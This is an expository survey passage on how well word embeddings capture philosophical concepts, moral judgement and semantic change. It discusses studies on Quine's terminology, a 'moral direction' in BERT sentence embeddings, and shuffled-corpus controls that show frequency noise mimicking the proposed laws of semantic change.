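In *Challenging Distributional Models with a Conceptual Network of Philosophical Terms*, Oortwijn, Bloem and colleagues (2021) built such a standard for the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Their corpus contained 228 of Quine's books and articles, about 2.15 million words of hand-corrected text. An expert took 74 terms from the index of Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) and sorted them into five groups: language ("noun"), ontology ("physical object"), reality ("stimulus"), mind ("conceptual scheme") and terms for analysing language ("quantifier"). Two other Quine specialists checked the groups independently and agreed with every placement.

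The groups reflect Quine's own views. "Physical object" and "stimulus" are in different groups because, for Quine, a physical object belongs to our ontology and not to reality. Many philosophers hold instead that the things we refer to are the same things that stimulate our senses.

The main test takes a target term, a second term from the same group and a third from another group. The vectors pass if the target has a higher cosine similarity with the second term than with the third. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time. Oortwijn and colleagues also calculated the Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between groups by the size of the largest group. Higher values mean tighter, better separated groups.

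| Vectors | Correct comparisons | Dunn index |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed PMI table, Quine only | 65.2% | 0.35 |
| Nonce2Vec, Wikipedia then Quine | 65.0% | 0.56 |
| word2vec, Wikipedia only | 59.6% | 0.17 |
| word2vec, Quine's sentences (best version) | 56.4% | 0.08 |

Nonce2Vec is a variant of word2vec for rare words. It initializes a term's vector as the sum of the Wikipedia-trained vectors of the words around it, then adjusts only that vector using Quine's sentences.

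The Wikipedia vectors are a control because they were not trained on Quine's works. They still got 59.6% right, less than six points below the best result. Much of the expert map therefore follows ordinary distinctions, such as that between parts of speech and physical things. Separating "physical object" from "stimulus" would be better evidence that the vectors had captured Quine's philosophy, but the overall percentages don't show how often any of them did this.

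Other measures gave worse results. When an algorithm sorted the terms into five clusters without using the experts' labels, the match with the experts' groups was close to random. A classifier that assigned each term to the group of its nearest neighbours put most terms in the two largest groups. Oortwijn and colleagues concluded that the results were "not good enough yet" for philosophers to use in exploring Quine's work or testing an interpretation of it.

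### Contextual vectors for the same terms

In *Comparing Contextual and Static Word Embeddings with Small Philosophical Data*, Zhou and Bloem ran nearly the same test on the contextual model ELMo. They averaged its vectors over all of a term's occurrences, so the test still compared one vector per term.

| Vectors | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| ELMo, general text then Quine | 0.74 |
| ELMo, Quine only (small version) | 0.69 |
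| Nonce2Vec | 0.67 |
| ELMo, general text only | 0.65 |
| word2vec, Wikipedia then Quine | 0.65 |

ELMo had an advantage over word2vec only after training on Quine. Nonce2Vec again had the highest Dunn index, at 0.52.

Shared wording inflates some of these scores. Zhou and Bloem represented each multi-word term by averaging the vectors of its words. All nine target terms that contain "term", such as "mass term" and "general term", belong to the language group, and all six that contain "object" belong to ontology. Even if every word had a random vector at right angles to the others, "mass term" and "general term" would have a cosine of 0.5, while "mass term" and "physical object" would have a cosine of 0. The vectors would put these terms in the right groups without containing any information about philosophy.

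The scores fit this explanation. On terms of several words, the small ELMo model scored 0.79 and word2vec scored 0.75. On single words, where averaging can't help, ELMo scored 0.69 and word2vec scored 0.56. Zhou and Bloem suggest that longer terms depend less on context, which may also be true. Either way, single words give the clearer comparison, and the contextual model did much better on them.

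### Asking the experts directly

An expert map covers only the terms its makers chose. Van Boven and Bloem (2021) instead showed Quine specialists the words that several embeddings placed near a target term, and asked which was most closely related to it. For "information", two experts chose "collateral", because collateral information plays a part in Quine's thought experiment about translating an unknown language. In a second task, the experts had to find the word that didn't belong in a small group.

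The two experts agreed on 58.1% of the questions about related words and 56.7% of those about odd words out. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.492 and 0.345 respectively. These values are within the range for ordinary word-similarity ratings. Van Boven and Bloem excluded a third expert's answers to the first task because that expert had found the test too difficult. Agreement was lower than for the unanimous map because the questions were different. Specialists agree that a noun is a linguistic item, but when asked which word is "most closely related", they have to choose between several kinds of relation.

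*Domain-Specific Evaluation of Word Embeddings for Philosophical Text using Direct Intrinsic Evaluation* (van Boven and Bloem, 2022) uses these tasks to compare six sets of vectors. The compressed PMI table made only from Quine's works received 31.5% of the votes for the most closely related word, compared with about 17% under an even split. A carefully tuned Nonce2Vec did better on rare terms, which often matter most to a philosopher. Word2vec did significantly worse than both at forming coherent groups, possibly in part because its learning rate, which controls how far each example moves a vector, started at forty times the usual value.

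The votes show which vectors produce related terms that specialists find sensible. Those vectors would help someone search a large body of work for relevant passages, but the votes don't show that the vectors support one reading of Quine over another.

### Maps for revising concepts

Some philosophers want to improve concepts as well as interpret them. In this work, called conceptual engineering, they look for terms that are vague, misleading or harmful and propose better meanings. In a standard example from astronomy, the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006 in a way that excluded Pluto.

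*BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (Haket and Daniels, 2025) offers a tool to show how people use a word before anyone tries to revise its meaning. Haket and Daniels computed a BERT vector for each occurrence of words such as "planet", "truth" and "marriage" in recorded conversations among 672 British speakers. They then reduced the vectors to a few dimensions, usually two, and grouped them with an algorithm. This produced four groups for "planet", which they interpreted as astronomical, environmental ("saving the planet"), metaphorical ("from another planet") and exaggerated ("worst thing on the planet").

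Haket and Daniels repeated the grouping from 1,000 random starting points and compared the results on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means random agreement. The average for "planet" was 0.96. The algorithm reliably finds the same groups in the same data, but this does not show that the groups are senses of the word, because a long, even cloud of points might also split in the same place every time. Haket and Daniels named the groups themselves after reading the examples and report no check by independent readers.

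The two-dimensional map also leaves out most of the variation. By the paper's own figures, the leading direction accounts for 9% of the variation in the vectors for "planet". The second direction can't account for more than the first, so the map shows at most 18%.

Haket and Daniels argue that because the groups overlap, revising the astronomical sense could disturb the others. The recordings can't test this, since they all date from after the 2006 redefinition. Comparing conversations from before and after 2006 would show whether the environmental sense changed along with the astronomical one.

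### Measuring how far people share a concept

Two people may also mean different things by the same word. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) proposed a way to measure this in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*. They asked 125 people to define nine concepts in 100 to 150 characters each, then turned the definitions into sentence embeddings. The sharedness of a concept is

S = (1 + average cosine between two people's definitions) / 2.

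The scores ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". They need a baseline, because unrelated definitions don't score zero. Definitions of "rose" and "jacket" had an average cosine of 0.330, which would give a sharedness of 0.665. The breadth of a term also affects its score. One person's definition of "rose" and another's of "flower" had an average cosine of 0.596, slightly higher than the 0.574 for two definitions of "plant". People may agree about plants but mention different features, because there are so many kinds.

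Durstewitz and Buehler validated the method in two ways. First, they found that definitions of the same concept were closer to each other than to definitions of other concepts, even without the target word. Second, they asked each person which of two descriptions was more typical of the concept, such as an oak in a forest or an orchid in a pot for "plant". People chose the description closer to their own definition 63.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people repeated their own choices 89.3% of the time.

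Most of this success did not depend on whose definition was used. Using someone else's definition gave 60.6%, so a person's own definition added only 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.0). Based on the published counts, a rule of always choosing the more popular description would have given 72%, although it requires knowing the answers in advance. The study therefore gives good evidence that the embeddings identify which concept a definition describes, but weak evidence that they capture an individual's version of that concept.

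A second score, idiosyncrasy, measures how much of the variation in distances between definitions comes from some people being far from everyone else. It was between 65% and 73% for all nine concepts. Durstewitz and Buehler take this as support for stable personal concepts, but each person defined each concept only once. Unusual wording would also put a definition far from all the others, and about 81% of the participants were not native English speakers. Asking the same people again a month later would help separate a stable understanding from a passing choice of words.

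### A direction from "don't" to "do"

Moral judgement varies between people too, but Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported that one direction in sentence embeddings tracks much of it. They chose 54 verbs, including "murder", "steal", "apologize" and "smile", and put each into ten questions such as "Should I steal?" and "Is it good behaviour to steal?" They embedded each question with a version of BERT trained to produce sentence embeddings, then averaged the vectors for each verb.

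They then used principal component analysis to find the direction m along which the verb vectors varied most. The moral score of any phrase with vector u is

score = u·m,

divided by a constant that puts "kill people" at −1. The direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the verbs.

To test it, they asked people 117 yes-or-no questions. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 participants in Darmstadt and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online from ten countries. In the table, −1 means everyone answered no and 1 means everyone answered yes.

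| Action | Moral direction | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The scores for "killing time" and "killing people" show that the direction doesn't depend on the verb alone. Another test used 966 pairs of sentences that differed in a few words or an added justification, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person. The direction identified the more acceptable sentence 84.16% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

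The analysis used no human ratings, but its result depended heavily on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues took strongly positive and strongly negative verbs from an earlier study and added neutral ones. Suppose that approval and physical effort lie along perpendicular directions, and that effort has a variance of 0.5 among the verbs. If half the verbs score 1 for approval and half score −1, approval has a variance of 1 and is the leading direction. If 90% of the verbs are neutral and the rest are evenly divided, approval has a variance of only 0.1 and effort leads instead. With randomly chosen verbs, the leading direction in the real embeddings accounted for only 14.73% of the variation on average, and its correlation with human answers was moderate at best. The embeddings contain the moral direction, but it stands out only when the chosen verbs differ mainly in how much people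 approve of them.

### Replications in other languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the test in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. Simply averaging a model's internal vectors mostly failed. In English the correlation with human answers was −0.13 for BERT and −0.30 for XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. After further training on labelled sentence pairs, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages. (An earlier study, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), had also reported higher agreement for XLM-R than for BERT.)

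The further training uses sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The moral direction may therefore depend partly on these labels as well as on ordinary text. But the plain averages could fail even if they contain the information, because a few large coordinates can dominate crowded vectors.

The human answers came from the original study, which had no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers, so a good correlation in Arabic is not evidence about Arab morality. Hämmerl and colleagues looked for cultural differences with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about fairness, loyalty and other values. None of the models' scores matched the average human pattern in any country studied. The models also handled negation so badly that the researchers removed "not" and "never"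 from two statements and reversed the scores.

The score can depend heavily on a single word, as examples from film subtitles show. XLM-R gave "Pure poison" a score of −0.69 but its German equivalent, "Pures Gift", 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. It also gave "Traitors like you!" a score of 0.72. Hämmerl and colleagues picked these cases from the sentence pairs with the largest disagreements, so they illustrate the kinds of mistake that occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

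### Morality or approval in general

The moral direction is based on questions about whether an act is polite, recommended or allowed, as well as whether it is good behaviour. People who say yes to having savings are probably praising prudence. The direction may therefore measure general approval, much like the bad-to-good dimension that Kozlowski and colleagues found in many scales. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) reports that moral scores from historical word embeddings correlate with pleasantness ratings for nearly 14,000 nouns. The paper treats this as support for its method, but a measure of pleasantness would pass the same test.

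Two later studies tried to separate morality from other things. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes for six moral foundations on the internal vectors of a small model, OLMo-2 1B. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.262. For six probes built the same way for sentiment, tense, grammaticality and other non-moral properties, it was 0.013, although these probes also worked perfectly. The moral probes clearly share something that unrelated properties don't, but it may be a contrast between bad and good, which tense and grammatical number lack. A fairer control would use several kinds of pleasant and unpleasant things that have nothing to do with morality. The paper mentions such a control but leaves it for later, so it doesn't show whether the shared part is moral or emotional.

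*Value Entanglement* (2026), which studies how language models confuse moral goodness with other kinds, compared moral sentences with sentences that were pleasant or unpleasant but morally neutral. For the confusion between moral and grammatical goodness, the average correlation was 0.37 with the moral sentences and 0.18 with the morally neutral ones. Pleasantness alone therefore doesn't explain that effect, though the results for economic value were mixed. The study also added pleasant clauses to immoral scenarios and unpleasant clauses to moral ones, because pleasantness and morality nearly always go together in ordinary examples.

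A single direction also can't distinguish one moral concern from another. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) describes an attempt to separate them in tweets. Training without labels gave no visible clusters. Adding people's moral labels produced distinct clusters for each virtue and vice.

### Records, judgements and theories

Schramowski and colleagues say that their models offer no "view on what is actually right or wrong" and that nobody should use them for advice. They measured how people write about acts, which agrees fairly well with how other people judge those acts, but the two can differ. Participants in Darmstadt were evenly divided about eating meat and those online mostly approved, yet eating meat scored −0.6 on the direction. That score may reflect articles about health or cruelty, but it doesn't show which group was right.

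Judging an act means weighing reasons, and someone who does so should change the verdict when a relevant fact changes. The sentence pairs give some evidence that the direction responds to such facts, but the trouble with negation is evidence against it. A moral theory must also explain the verdict. Schramowski and colleagues connect their work with deontological ethics, in which rules determine whether an act is right. But a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would also condemn killing people. Scores that fit both theories can't support one over the other.

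Schramowski and colleagues used the direction to filter the words that GPT-2 could choose next. On prompts that already tended towards abuse, the strictest filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 0.71 to 0.29. This shows that a separate program can use the direction to control a model's output, but it doesn't show that BERT or GPT-2 uses the direction itself.

### Laws of semantic change

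The writing that embeddings summarize also changes over time. In the early twentieth century, "broadcast" meant scattering seeds and "gay" meant cheerful. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky trained separate vectors for each decade on six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese, most of which covered two centuries.

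Training does not fix the rotation of the embedding space, so Hamilton and colleagues first rotated each decade's vectors to match the next decade's as closely as possible. They then measured the change in a word's meaning as one minus the cosine between its vectors from the two decades.

Hamilton and colleagues checked the method against changes of meaning recorded in dictionaries and earlier research. On the largest English collection, the word2vec vectors moved in the right direction in every case, and 88.9% of the movements were statistically significant. Finding unknown changes was harder. Of the ten words whose word2vec vectors moved most in English fiction, the researchers judged that seven had genuinely changed meaning. One of the other three, "romance", had moved because of advertisements on the covers of novels.

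They then proposed two laws. According to the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly, so that

log(rate of change) = a + b · log(frequency), with b below zero.

According to the law of innovation, words with more senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer senses.

### A corpus in which nothing changes

In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested these laws on text in which no change was possible. They took five-word passages from English fiction published between 1900 and 1999 and grouped them by decade. For the control, they shuffled the passages among the decades. Each artificial "decade" then contained text from the whole century, so any apparent change between decades had to be noise.

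The table also covers a third law, proposed by Dubossarsky and others in 2015, that words for typical members of a category, such as "robin" for birds, change meaning more slowly than words for less typical ones, such as "parrot". The first four rows of the table use vectors compressed from a PMI matrix.

| | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
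| Variation in change explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Explained by frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Explained by frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |
| Explained by frequency, uncompressed PMI table | 8% | 0% |

Most of the effect described by the law of conformity therefore also appears in text where no word has changed its meaning. The remaining effect is the difference between the columns, about 11 points with compressed vectors and 8 without compression. Dubossarsky and colleagues accept that a real effect may exist but say it is much smaller than the earlier work suggested.

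They also call the law of innovation largely a product of word frequency. In the compressed vectors, the coefficient for number of senses was almost the same in real and shuffled text (0.43 and 0.40), which supports this claim. In the uncompressed table it was 0.49 in real text and −0.52 in shuffled text, so the control did not reproduce the law there. But frequency and number of senses together explained only 9% of the variation in the real decades, so the two laws account for little of it.

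### How noise comes to look like change

Rare words seem to change more because a few examples give a less reliable vector. Suppose a word's true vector is v, and that each decade's estimate adds a random error at right angles to v and to the other decade's error. If the squared length of the error, relative to that of v, is c/n for a word that occurs n times, the distance between the two estimates is

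1 − cos = 1 − 1/(1 + c/n) = c/(n + c).

With c = 100, a word that never changes its meaning gets these scores:

| Occurrences in each decade | Apparent change |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 |

Among the more frequent words, those with ten times as many occurrences show about a tenth of the apparent change. Noise alone produces this pattern, which is the law of conformity with b close to −1.

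In real vectors, a difference in word frequency can look like a difference in meaning, as with the rare names in van Loon and colleagues' tweets. Dubossarsky and colleagues compared 30 samples of text, all from 1999. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change in meaning was −0.915 for raw co-occurrence counts, −0.295 for the PMI table, and −0.793 after compression. They found that compression distorts the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones. Word2vec gave similar results to the compressed table.

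Word2vec starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give somewhat different vectors. Rotating one set to match the other removes only part of the difference, because the training objective also allows the vectors to be stretched. A researcher who trains one model for each decade can't tell this variation from a change in meaning.

The control also affects how we should read later support for the law. *Words are Malleable* (2017) reports that conformity holds strongly between the speeches of Labour and Conservative politicians in the Thatcher years, while innovation does not. The parties may well have used rare words differently, but noise would produce the same pattern. A 2018 survey, *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, says it is an open question whether such laws exist.

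*How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) compared general tweets with tweets about the pandemic. Words that had been frequent before the pandemic were more stable, as the law predicts, but words that were frequent in the pandemic tweets had shifted more. Noise makes frequent words look stable, so it can't easily explain the second result. The subject of the tweets may explain it, since a word can appear alongside different words without gaining a new sense.

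### What later work recommends

Dubossarsky and colleagues recommend comparing every claimed change with a control corpus in which no change can have occurred. *Word Embeddings* (2020) applies the idea to word2vec, GloVe and fastText, using a randomly composed corpus to separate real change from the methods' variability. Oortwijn and colleagues collect further advice that researchers merge two real words into an artificial one to create a change of known size, include control words whose meanings should stay the same, and compare several kinds of embedding. Researchers can also train the same model repeatedly from different random starts. Oortwijn and colleagues trained their best Nonce2Vec model 25 times, and its score on the expert map stayed between 64.0% and 65.2%.

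They also recommend stating in advance how a concept's relations to other concepts should have changed, because a word's vector can move for reasons unrelated to the concept. This matters especially for philosophical texts, whose key terms are often rare. Oortwijn and colleagues expected terms such as "prelinguistic quality space" to occur very few times in Quine's works. They do not yet expect embeddings trained on such small collections to reveal real conceptual change, since the vectors already have trouble representing a single philosopher's concepts even without change over time.
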